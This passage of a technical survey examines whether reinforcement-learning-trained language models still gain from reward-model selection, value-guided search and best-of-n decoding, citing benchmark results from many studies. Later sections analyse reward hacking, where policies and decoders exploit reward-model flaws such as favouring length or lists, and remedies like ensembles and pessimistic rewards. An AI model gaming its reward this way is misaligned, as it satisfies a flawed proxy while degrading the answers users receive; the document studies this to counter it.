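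Search added about 30 points before RL, 13.5 after GRPO and 7.7 after ReST-GRPO. It helped less after better training, but the best result still came from combining the two. On BigCodeBench, another coding benchmark, search added only 1.3 points after GRPO and 3 after ReST-GRPO. Search is also slow, taking about 41.5 seconds per APPS problem. In the same time, drawing 260 programs and using the value model to pick one gave 61.9%.

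The same experiments show roughly how much it matters that the value model matches the policy. When Zhoubian and colleagues guided the final ReST-GRPO policy with the value model they had fitted before any RL, accuracy was 63.0%, only 1.2 points lower than with the matched value model. The difference was also about 1 point on each of the other four benchmarks. An old value model can therefore remain useful when RL pursues the same reward, though this might not hold if the reward were different. The result also suggests that learning from unfinished text mattered more in the PPO-MCTS ablation than an exact match with the policy.

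Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, went further from the matched case. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on solutions completed by a small reasoning model, then used it to guide that model and two larger ones. The decoder compares two continuations of 4,096 tokens, keeps the better one and repeats. Several such searches run in parallel and vote on the final answer, with votes weighted by value. On four sets of competition problems, the average accuracy was:

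| Size of guided model | Solutions generated | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The gain almost disappeared with the largest model. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its solutions no longer resembled the ones the value model had learned from, although the smaller number of solutions may also have contributed. Results got worse as blocks got shorter, down to 16 tokens. The value model runs only at the end of a block, so scoring adds less than 1% to the computation needed for generation. Most of the added computation comes from the extra drafts.

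More recent systems for agents, which act over many steps, use the same idea. *KARL* (2026) describes an RL-trained agent guided by a 4-billion-parameter value model, which was trained on the agent's own outputs to predict success. Instead of a value model, Bhandari and colleagues use a stronger language model to choose among four or eight candidate actions at each turn. This improved pass rates by 5–10% on tasks in a computer terminal, but it depends on having a stronger model.

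### Why fine-grained rewards suit this method

With fine-grained rewards, PPO trains its value model to predict the sum of future relevance, factuality and completeness rewards, minus future KL penalties. A decoder needs this prediction, and the fine-grained reward models can't provide it. The search formula can also stay the same, because when a token ends a sentence, r(s, a) includes the reward for that sentence and V̄(s′) covers the rest of the answer.

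The value model could therefore break the tie between "Argon comes third" and "Nitrogen makes up about 78% of the air", which each earn 0.8 from the sentence rewards. Suppose it predicts a further reward of 0.3 after the argon sentence, because the answer is then complete, and 0 after the nitrogen sentence. The totals are 1.1 and 0.8, so the decoder picks the argon sentence.

Such a value model is probably better used to choose between whole sentences than to search token by token. A decoder could draft several versions of the next sentence, add each one's rewards to the value model's prediction at its end, and keep the draft with the highest total. Researchers already do the equivalent outside language. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) scores short simulated continuations by the rewards they collect plus the value of the state they reach, and *DriveZero* (2026) reuses PPO's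 value model in a similar way to choose driving actions. With eight drafts per sentence, generation would take about eight times the usual compute, compared with 100 times for PPO-MCTS at S = 50. The value model would also compare sentences, which differ more than single tokens do.

No published experiment appears to have tried either version with fine-grained human feedback, although either would have been easy to set up. Liu supplied the PPO code that Wu and colleagues used, the two papers share an author, and PPO-MCTS can replace the standard text-generation function in a widely used software library. A first test could run PPO-MCTS on the sentence-level detoxification policy.

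The value models in the fine-grained experiments may be too weak to guide decoding well. To save GPU memory, Wu and colleagues paired each policy with a smaller value model, using T5-base with a T5-large policy and the smallest GPT-2 with a GPT-2 large policy. Smaller value models would reduce the compute needed for each simulation, but they probably rank continuations less well. Wu and colleagues list the effect of value-model size among their open questions.

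The value model also has the reward weights built in. One trained with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 predicts a single weighted total, so a decoder can't use it to give a particular user shorter or more complete answers. A value model with a separate output for each reward would allow that, and PPO could train it on the same data. It would still learn only from the reward models' scores, so if the factuality model scores a false sentence as correct, the value model will learn to steer towards similar sentences.

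## Does selecting outputs with a reward model still help after training on one?

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to train a policy on a reward model, sample several answers from the trained policy, and use a reward model to pick one. This requires neither a value model nor a search tree. In the ideal case, using the same reward twice only strengthens the shift toward high-reward answers that training already produced. Real policies fall short of that ideal, and tree search did improve policies already trained with PPO. Measuring how much the benefits of training and selection overlap takes an experiment with four conditions: neither method, training alone, selection alone, and both.

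Measuring gains in percentage points can exaggerate the overlap between training and selection. Suppose a policy gets 40% of questions wrong, training alone cuts that to 30%, and selection alone cuts it to 16%. If training also removes a quarter of the errors left after selection, the two together leave 12%. Training then lowers the error rate by 4 points instead of 10, although it removes the same share of errors. That share is a fairer measure, but still a rough one, because the errors that remain after selection are probably harder to fix than average.

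### Whole-answer feedback

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and citing the pages they found. About 6,000 human demonstrations taught the models to browse, and the resulting imitation policy was the base model. The researchers then trained a holistic reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of whole answers. They used it in two ways, as the reward for PPO and as the selector in best-of-64. With the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, human judges preferred each version to the base model's single answers this often:

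| Policy | One answer | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 68% |
| After RL | 58% | little better than best-of-64 alone |

In the standard reward-model formula, a 68% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.75 and a 58% preference to a gap of 0.32. If the two gaps added up, judges would prefer the combination to the base model about 75% of the time and to best-of-64 alone 58% of the time. RL added far less than this to selection, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of their final models. They suspected that the two methods had exploited the same reward model and that RL had made the answers less varied.

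Selection also had advantages over RL. Making 64 attempts at a question let the model visit many more websites, and the reward model could then judge each attempt by what it had found. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model also came from the base model and best-of-n, so it was better prepared to judge those kinds of answer than the ones RL produced. However, the RL policy needs only one attempt per question, and Nakano and colleagues recommend it when little computation is available for answering.

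Even the 58% depends on the baseline. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they first saw between the base model and the RL policy just by carefully tuning the base model's training time and sampling temperature.

### Step feedback on school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran a fuller version of the experiment on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They fine-tuned it on human-written solutions and trained two reward models. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned to predict only whether a solution ended in the right answer. The process reward model (PRM) learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake, so its feedback is the closest here to Wu and colleagues' fine-grained annotations.

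The researchers sampled 96 solutions and chose an answer by weighted vote. They added up the reward model's probabilities for the solutions that reached each final answer, then selected the answer with the highest total. Suppose three of five solutions arrive at 12, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and two arrive at 14, with 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote would select 12, but the weighted vote selects 14 because its total is 1.5, compared with 0.6 for 12.

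The percentages of wrong final answers on the 1,319 test problems were:

| Policy | Greedy | Majority vote | Weighted vote, ORM | Weighted vote, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.8 | 14.1 |
| RL on the ORM | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | |
| RL on the PRM | 34.4 | 17.6 | | 12.9 |

Training on the ORM removed 24% of the errors in greedy answers, but only 14% of the errors left after a weighted vote with the same ORM. For the PRM, the figures are 16% and 9%, though the 9% reflects a difference of 1.2 points, or about 16 problems, and could be largely noise. The ORM vote lost much less of its benefit after RL, removing 59% of greedy errors compared with 64% for the supervised policy. Adding the vote after RL therefore still helps a great deal, but RL adds little if a developer already votes over 96 solutions.

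This is unsurprising given how Uesato and colleagues ran RL. They used expert iteration, which alternates between search and imitation, rather than PPO. In the PRM version, the policy drafts 96 candidates for each step of a solution and the PRM picks the best. In the ORM version, the reward model picks the best of 96 whole solutions. The researchers then fine-tune the policy on the selected solutions and start again. Either way, the policy learns to write in one attempt what selection would have found in 96. Selecting again with the same model at test time partly repeats what the policy has already learned.

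Uesato and colleagues also asked people to check the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was correct. With majority voting, 11.4% of these solutions from the supervised policy contained a mistake. Selection with the ORM cut this to 4.4%, and selection with the PRM cut it to 3.5%. Adding RL gave 3.4% with the ORM and 3.8% with the PRM. The annotators checked only 200 problems per model, and the uncertainty ranges run from near zero to about 8%, so the four results with selection are indistinguishable and don't show a further benefit from RL.

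The two reward models behaved alike partly because the ORM, though trained on outcome labels, learned to approximate human judgments of individual steps. Its predictions for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues think recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer, and they warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

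### Step labels without human annotators

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, crossed PPO with selection on a much smaller model, Mistral-7B. They replaced human step labels with automatic ones. Another model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as good if at least one attempt reached the right answer. The resulting step scorer rewarded the policy after every step during PPO. At test time it scored 256 solutions per problem, and each solution's score was that of its weakest step. Accuracy before and after PPO, in percent, was:

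| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K | Gain | MATH | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one answer | 77.9 → 84.1 | 6.2 | 28.6 → 33.0 | 4.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.9 → 87.4 | 3.5 | 35.1 → 42.3 | 7.2 |
| Step scorer | 87.1 → 88.4 | 1.3 | 37.3 → 41.1 | 3.8 |
| Vote weighted by step scorer | 86.3 → 89.1 | 2.8 | 38.3 → 43.5 | 5.2 |

MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. The greedy results cover its whole test set and the others cover a subset of 500 problems, so the first MATH row isn't strictly comparable with the rest. However, Wang, Li and colleagues found that the subset gives similar results to the whole set.

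On GSM8K, the pattern matches Uesato and colleagues' results. PPO removed 28% of the greedy errors but only 10% of the errors left after selection by its own reward model. On the harder MATH problems, it removed about 6% in both cases, which suggests that the gains from training and selection don't overlap. GSM8K solutions need fewer steps, and 256 attempts by even the untrained policy probably include a correct one for most problems. On MATH, a weak policy may fail on every attempt, and then selection cannot help but training can.

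On MATH, the majority vote gained the most from PPO, 7.2 points. It uses no reward model, so it cannot compound the errors of the one used in training. Before PPO, the step scorer alone beat the vote by 2.2 points on MATH, but afterwards it lost by 1.2, a swing of about 17 problems out of 500. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which they had not updated and which they say was no longer good enough to judge the stronger policy. On GSM8K the scorer still beat the vote after PPO, but its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Combining the vote and the scorer worked best on both datasets after training.

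A later version of the same experiment came out better for the scorer. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *WizardMath*, also trained Mistral-7B with PPO and also selected from 256 solutions, but GPT-4 labelled the steps for their PRM. They trained with two different reward models and selected with both, which shows whether using the same one twice causes any extra loss. Accuracy on MATH was:

| Policy | Greedy | Majority vote | ORM selects | PRM selects |
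|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.1 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| PPO on the ORM | 49.6 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| PPO on the PRM | 52.7 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 64.7 |

Training on the PRM added 3.0 points over the supervised policy when the PRM also selected the outputs, and 2.5 when the ORM selected them. If reusing a reward model were the main source of redundancy, the gain should have been smaller under PRM selection. Replacing the ORM with the PRM helped more in selection than in training. It added 3.9 points as the selector for either trained policy and 1.4 points as the training reward under either selector.

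The gains from training and selection barely overlapped here, measured by the share of errors removed. On MATH, PPO training on the PRM removed 9% of the errors made with greedy decoding and 8% of those left after PRM selection. On GSM8K, it removed 26% and 21%.

The contrast with *MATH-SHEPHERD* is smaller than it looks, because Luo and colleagues describe their selector as a vote weighted by the PRM's scores. The comparable method in *MATH-SHEPHERD* also beat the plain vote after PPO, though its lead on MATH fell from 3.2 points to 1.2. The lead of Luo and colleagues' GPT-4-labelled PRM over the plain vote rose from 4.2 points to 5.4. Better labels are the most likely reason, but the two projects also used different supervised data. Luo and colleagues reward the policy for a whole solution with the score of its weakest step, so their training signal was coarser than their step labels.

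### A decoder on top of preference optimization

Mudgal and colleagues tested a different kind of selection, in which a prefix scorer picks the best of K passages at each step as the text is generated. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with DPO for helpfulness and harmlessness, then applied this method to it. They did not retrain the prefix scorer, which they had fitted to the model before DPO.

With K = 8, this combination matched the same decoder with K = 32 on the original model, and it did slightly better at larger divergences. Training therefore cut the number of drafts needed by three quarters, which agrees with the earlier theoretical result that a decoder needs far fewer drafts when training has already supplied part of the tilt.

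The researchers matched the two systems at a KL divergence of about 5 nats, which for the combination is the sum of 2.5 from DPO and 2.5 from decoding. That sum is doubtful. It may be too low because both steps optimized for the same reward, and in the normal-distribution example two such steps of 2.5 nats gave a total of 10 nats, though the decoder's 2.5 is itself an upper bound, which could make the sum too high. The saving in drafts is better supported than the claim that the two systems have equal divergence.

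With four drafts, passage-by-passage selection on the DPO model did no better than best-of-4 on the same model. The two methods generate about as many tokens, so the prefix scorer's only advantage was that users would see the first passage sooner. When the reward was answer length, passage-by-passage selection on the original model beat DPO followed by best-of-K at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead widened with K. Length is easy for a prefix scorer to predict, and a length reward has no errors to exploit.

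DPO is not reinforcement learning, but this version is close to it, because the policy wrote two new answers to each prompt and was trained to favour the one the reward model scored higher. DPO and RLHF also aim at the same ideal policy, so RLHF should also make good drafts more frequent and reduce the number the decoder needs. The saving probably won't be fourfold again, because it depends on how close training comes to the ideal policy and how varied the drafts remain, and PPO may differ from DPO in both.

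### Larger and more recent systems

Most of these policies are small or old by current standards, and much of the recent work concerns coding agents. An agent reads a bug report, looks through the code, edits files and runs tests, often over dozens of steps. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that takes the complete record of such an attempt and gives a probability that the attempt solved the problem. Its labels came from running tests, not from human judgment, and it gives each attempt one score, so it is a holistic reward model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked, choosing among 32 attempts had these effects:

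| Agent | One attempt | Reward model selects | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 62.0% | 21% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 74.6% | 23% |

Shum and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder among the models whose developers used RL with test results as the reward. Selection therefore removed more than a fifth of the failures that RL had left, and it worked as well for the stronger agent as for the weaker one. This result deserves more weight than *WebGPT* or *MATH-SHEPHERD* on whether selection still helps after RL, because the policies are far stronger and the tasks are closer to real work. It is consistent with the coding experiments with value-guided search, where the gain shrank after better training but never disappeared.

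The reward model used for selection provided information that the agents' training lacked, because it gives the whole attempt a graded score rather than only a pass or a fail, as a test does. When Shum and colleagues used the reward model for RL in place of test results, the policy solved 3 percentage points more of the benchmark. Their headline results report selection and RL with the reward model separately, so they don't show how much of the 3-point gain would remain if the same model also selected the outputs.

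Xiong and colleagues also used one reasoning judge both to choose fine-tuning data and to check solutions as the policy writes them. The policy writes one chunk, the judge accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the policy tries again, up to five times. This search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two sets of problems from 57.4% to 63.3%, and the policy wrote about 45% more text than ended up in its solutions. Fine-tuning on solutions the judge chose raised greedy accuracy to 63.0%, which takes extra computation once instead of on every problem. Xiong and colleagues did not run the search on the fine-tuned policy, so their results don't show whether combining the two methods would improve accuracy further.

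*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reusing fine-grained feedback at both stages. A rubric-based process reward model scores an agent's intermediate steps during RL. At test time, the same model scores several candidate actions at each step, and the agent drops the poor ones. This lets the agent abandon a bad direction after one action, whereas an agent that selects only among finished attempts must complete every bad one. Han and colleagues report large improvements for models of 4 and 30 billion parameters, with less text and shorter waits. However, the pipeline also included 60,000 training problems and example solutions pruned to their shortest successful path, so it is hard to tell from the overall results how much the reward model contributed at either stage.

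*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) does the same for mathematical proofs, using a verifier to supply the reward for a proof-writing model that also learns to find and repair faults in its own proofs before submitting them. With a lot of computation at test time, the system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition. When proofs became too hard for the verifier, the developers used extra verification to label them and trained the verifier further on them, without human annotators. They thus avoided the situation Wang, Li and colleagues faced, in which the policy had improved but the scorer had not changed.

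These systems show that current developers train and verify with the same kind of model. They are less useful for measuring overlap, because most of the reported gains are for whole pipelines. The small mathematical models remain the best evidence on overlap.

### When the gains add up

Much depends on how good the drafts were before training. Uesato and colleagues ran RL from two starting points. The first was the model fine-tuned on human solutions, where RL added little to selection. The second was the untuned model with five worked examples in its prompt:

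| Policy | Greedy error | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples only | 54.3% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| After RL on the ORM | 31.5% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

Here RL removed 42% of the errors from greedy decoding and 50% of the errors that remained after the weighted vote, so the gains did not overlap. The poor starting policy produced too few good solutions for the selector to choose from, and RL produced more. In this version, the researchers also retrained the reward model after every round, so it kept pace with the policy. Nearly all developers now begin with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, which produces a policy closer to the other starting point.

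The number of drafts matters for the same reason. With 64 or 96 drafts per question, selection can find good answers even if they are rare, but with only a few, training has to make good answers common first. RL therefore combines best with selection from a few drafts, which is all that is practical for a product with many users. *WebGPT* and the experiments of Mudgal and colleagues both suggest this, although neither varied the number of drafts finely enough to show how many it takes for the benefit of training to fade.

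Selection still helps after training only if the scorer can distinguish the trained policy's good answers from its bad ones. When Wang, Li and colleagues tested scorers and policies of different sizes, a 70-billion-parameter scorer selected better as the number of candidates grew, while 7-billion-parameter scorers selected worse. A small scorer paired with a large policy did worse than a plain majority vote. Training a policy has a similar effect to enlarging it, because the remaining wrong answers look more plausible. More training data for the scorer can partly make up for this. Shum and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could select worse as candidates were added, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally selected better.

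A scorer that selects well may be a poor training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that improved an agent almost equally as selectors, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. RL made steady progress with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other. The model that trained well separated successful from failed attempts much better overall, and its scores were three times closer to the true success rates. Suppose a scorer gives two successful attempts 0.9 and 0.2 and two failures 0.7 and 0.6. It selects correctly because the top score belongs to a success, but as a training reward it would favor both failures over the second success. Best-of-n uses only the top of the ranking, while RL uses every score. A developer who wants one reward model for both jobs should therefore test it on all kinds of attempts, and may do better to keep a weaker one for selection only.

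Finally, a reward model can be used at decoding time to flag questions that are too hard, which a single answer can't do however much the policy is trained. Uesato and colleagues let their supervised policy decline the 30% of problems on which the PRM's score for the chosen solution was lowest. The error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A developer might keep the reward model for this purpose even after RL has provided most of the gain that selection used to add.

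The policies that Wu and colleagues trained on fine-grained rewards seem likely to gain from selection. Their base model was small, and PPO moved it much less than the ideal formula predicts, so a trained policy's answers to the same question should still vary in quality. The main limitation is the quality of the reward models. The factuality model did only about 10 points better than always answering "no error", and a trained policy has already learned to write sentences that this model scores highly. A direct test would sample eight answers per question from both the supervised and the trained policy and select the best by the sum of the three rewards. People would need to judge the results, because the reward models would have been used to train one policy and to select answers from both.

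## When do training and decoding work against each other?

Selecting among drafts during decoding usually helps trained policies less than untrained ones, and combining training with guided decoding can sometimes do worse than using either alone. Both stages may exploit the same errors in a reward model, or training may make the drafts too similar for selection to help much. The policy may also produce text unlike any its scorer was trained on, and the decoder may steer away from something that training rewarded. Researchers have proposed remedies for all of these problems but have rarely tested them on training and decoding together.

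### Both stages exploit the same errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation with a method that later studies copied. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage of training would cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and took the large model's score, which they called the gold reward, as the measure of the answers' true quality.

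As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

α describes how fast the reward rises at first, and β describes how soon the proxy's errors start to dominate. Each method has its own values of α and β, and larger proxies had a smaller β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the formula for this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

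Gao and colleagues distinguish several kinds of error, including plain noise in the proxy. If the noise varies as much as true quality, only half of any gain in score is real, but quality still rises. They think the later fall in quality comes mainly from text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within that data, so the proxy learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping.

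They ran RL and best-of-n separately, so the curves do not show what happens when a developer applies one after the other. An invented example does. Suppose a reward model ranks the base model's answers correctly except for the top 5%, which exploit a flaw in it and are worthless. Give every other answer a true quality equal to its rank, from 0 for the worst to 0.95. The average true quality of the selected answer is then:

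| Drafts from the base model | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.39 |

Now suppose training has taught the policy to write in one attempt what best-of-4 would have selected from the base model. A single draft from this policy then gives the highest average quality. Using best-of-4 on top of it gives the same distribution of answers as best-of-16 on the base model, because the numbers of drafts multiply. This lowers average quality from 0.62 to 0.39, which is worse than the base model's single answer, even though the reward model's score rises.

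The values in the table rise and fall only once. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, in general, the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. A developer can therefore search for the peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it using a calibration set of answers scored by both the reward model and a more trusted judge. In one of their tests, the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Even so, from about 50 drafts onward, a tuned version of soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

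Khalaf and colleagues used policies that had not been through RLHF. In a system that combines RLHF with guided decoding, the calibration answers would have to come from the trained policy, since the example shows how wrong the base model's best n can be after training. The method also needs a judge better than the reward model, and a developer who has one might prefer to train the policy with that judge instead.

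### How much optimisation the data can support

Using a different reward model at each stage doesn't fully separate their errors if both models learned from the same human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the comparisons themselves. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

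gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the base model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise the limit. If p were 1%, 30,000 comparisons would support about 6.4 nats and 300,000 would support about 8.7, a gain of only 2.3 nats from ten times as much data.

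The proof applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, including one that combines RL with guided decoding, where K is measured from the base model to the final output. RL and a decoder that rely on the same comparisons share one budget. If RL has used it up, the decoder can still raise the reward model's score, but it can't raise the limit on quality.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward that selection could reach grew in proportion to √(ln M), and this curve explained at least 95% of the variation in most settings. They tested best-of-n and a tilt over a fixed set of sampled answers, and left trained policies and real human preferences to future work. In practice, the value of p is unknown, so a developer can't use the formula to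 calculate a safe number of nats.

Skipping the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues used to describe overoptimization in RL also fits DPO and similar methods.

### Ensembles, pessimism and separate reward models

Several reward models are harder to exploit than one if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n, this eliminated the decline in true reward at large n and improved true reward by about 30% compared with using one model. The improvement was about 75% when they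 flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

Those figures are for n = 12,500, where performance with a single reward model is well past its peak, so a product that drafts eight answers would probably gain much less. PPO still over-optimised against the ensemble until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

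Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, and their evidence is closer to practice because they used human preference data. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the supervised policy 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and using five separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. However, separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and all five models must score every draft.

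All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. Using RL to train a dialogue policy for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model scored these changes higher, so a decoder using the same ensemble would favour them again. Both groups ran best-of-n and RL separately and never combined them.

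Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, modify a single reward model instead. Their method, PET, repeatedly runs best-of-n with the current reward model and lowers the scores of the winners relative to ordinary answers. At the same time, the model must continue to predict the human choices in its training data. It therefore keeps a high score for an answer only where the data support one. The percentage of summaries that a language model judged better than a human-written one was:

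| Drafts | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The gain is almost 10 points with 16 drafts but under 3 with 128. Accuracy with the pessimistic model doesn't rise steadily with the number of drafts, which suggests that differences of two or three points are noise.

For RL, pessimism could replace the KL penalty but did not improve on it. Without the penalty, a PPO policy won 40.8% of comparisons when trained with the pessimistic reward model and 7.2% when trained with the ordinary one. The ordinary model with the penalty gave 40.2%, and using both pessimism and the penalty gave 36.0%. Xu and colleagues did not apply best-of-n to their PPO policies. Doing so would probably require running PET again on drafts from the trained policy, since the original pessimistic model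 was trained to give lower scores only to the drafts that best-of-n selected from the supervised model.

A developer could also train on one reward model and select with another. Suppose each model's score is true quality plus its own independent noise, and that quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1. If training and selection apply equal tilts that together raise true quality by 2, the KL divergence from the original model is 4 nats when both use the same reward model, but 3 nats when they use different ones, because only one tilt raises each model's noise. At 4 nats, using different models would raise quality by 2.31, or about 15% more.

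Real reward models are only partly independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two models with separate pretraining disagreed on the best of the same 16 drafts more than half the time, yet such models all gave lists higher scores. Luo and colleagues' crossed experiment on mathematics tested a stacked system directly, and reusing the training reward model for decoding did no visible harm. A policy probably has less room to raise its score through style in mathematics solutions than in open-ended answers.

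### Fewer differences between drafts

Best-of-n depends on the drafts being different. If the rewards of a policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of eight drafts is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for four drafts and 2.34 for 64. Halving the standard deviation halves the gain, so the best of eight is then only 0.71 of the original standard deviations above the mean. It would take more than 250 drafts to match the original gain.

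Suppose RL raises a policy's average reward by one standard deviation but halves the spread. In units of the base model's standard deviation, the expected reward is:

| Drafts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |

Training still helps with eight drafts, but much less than with one. Beyond about 27 drafts, the untrained model does better. This could partly explain why RL added so little to best-of-64 in *WebGPT*.

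RL doesn't have to narrow the spread of rewards, since an ideal tilt leaves it unchanged when they are normally distributed. Narrowing is unavoidable when the reward has a ceiling, but it can be harmless. If answers are either right or wrong, the standard deviation falls from 0.50 when half are right to 0.22 when 95% are, because fewer errors are left to remove. Narrowing is harmful when the policy settles on one decent way of answering and almost stops producing better ones.

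Surveys of RLHF regard some narrowing of outputs as normal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy, where a few answers take most of the probability, among the models' known limitations. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a trade-off in which better-aligned models produce less varied text. To counter this, it adds a reward during RL that encourages the policy to explore unfamiliar text. The resulting policies matched ordinary RLHF in alignment quality and were more diverse in both wording and meaning. Best-of-n may not gain more from these policies, because answers can differ a great deal and still earn the same reward.

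Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, is the easiest way to get different drafts. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 to draw drafts for best-of-n, compared with 0.1 for single answers. However, *RLHF Deciphered* warns that results can be poor when the sampling settings differ from those used in RL. Raising the temperature also can't restore good answers that training has made extremely unlikely.

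To decide whether to generate more drafts, a developer can sample perhaps 16 answers to each prompt before and after RL and compare the standard deviation of their rewards within each prompt. Ideally, a reward model that was not used in training would score the answers.

### A scorer that learned from older text

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. RL changes the policy, and best-of-n then picks the least typical of the new policy's answers. As a result, the reward model makes more mistakes just when the decoder starts to rely on it.

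Eisenstein and colleagues observed this during RL on summaries. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and checked whether different reward models ranked them in the same order. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Yet the models were nearly interchangeable on the original data, where the largest ones matched human choices 71.4% of the time (±0.8 points). Accuracy on the original test pairs therefore can't show that a scorer is out of date.

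The harm from an outdated scorer varies a lot. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, the step scorer alone did worse than a plain majority vote on the harder problems after PPO, while in *ReST-RL* a value model fitted before RL lowered accuracy by only about one point.

One remedy is to make the decoder avoid answers that the reward model is unlikely to understand. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network does this poorly for unusual answers, so the size of its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The decoder subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and selects the highest result. With 512 drafts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy was:

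| Task | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The gain from caution on GSM8K is smaller than it looks, about 3 points for a developer who tunes n. The reward model alone reached 79.3% with fewer drafts, and the best result with caution was 82.6%. On the two harder tasks, the reward model was so misleading that the decoder did better by ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer. Caution limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it can't identify a good answer that the reward model misjudges.

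Of these remedies, this one was tested in the setting closest to a stack of RL and guided decoding, because the policy had already been instruction-tuned and the reward model came from a separate project. A stack that reuses its training reward for decoding would need more care. Yu and colleagues train the small network on the policy's own answers as a substitute for the reward model's training data, but after RL the policy's answers no longer resemble that data. A network trained on the new answers would not penalise the policy's new habits, including any that exploit the reward model, because they would resemble its own training data. The network should instead be trained on the policy's answers from before RL.

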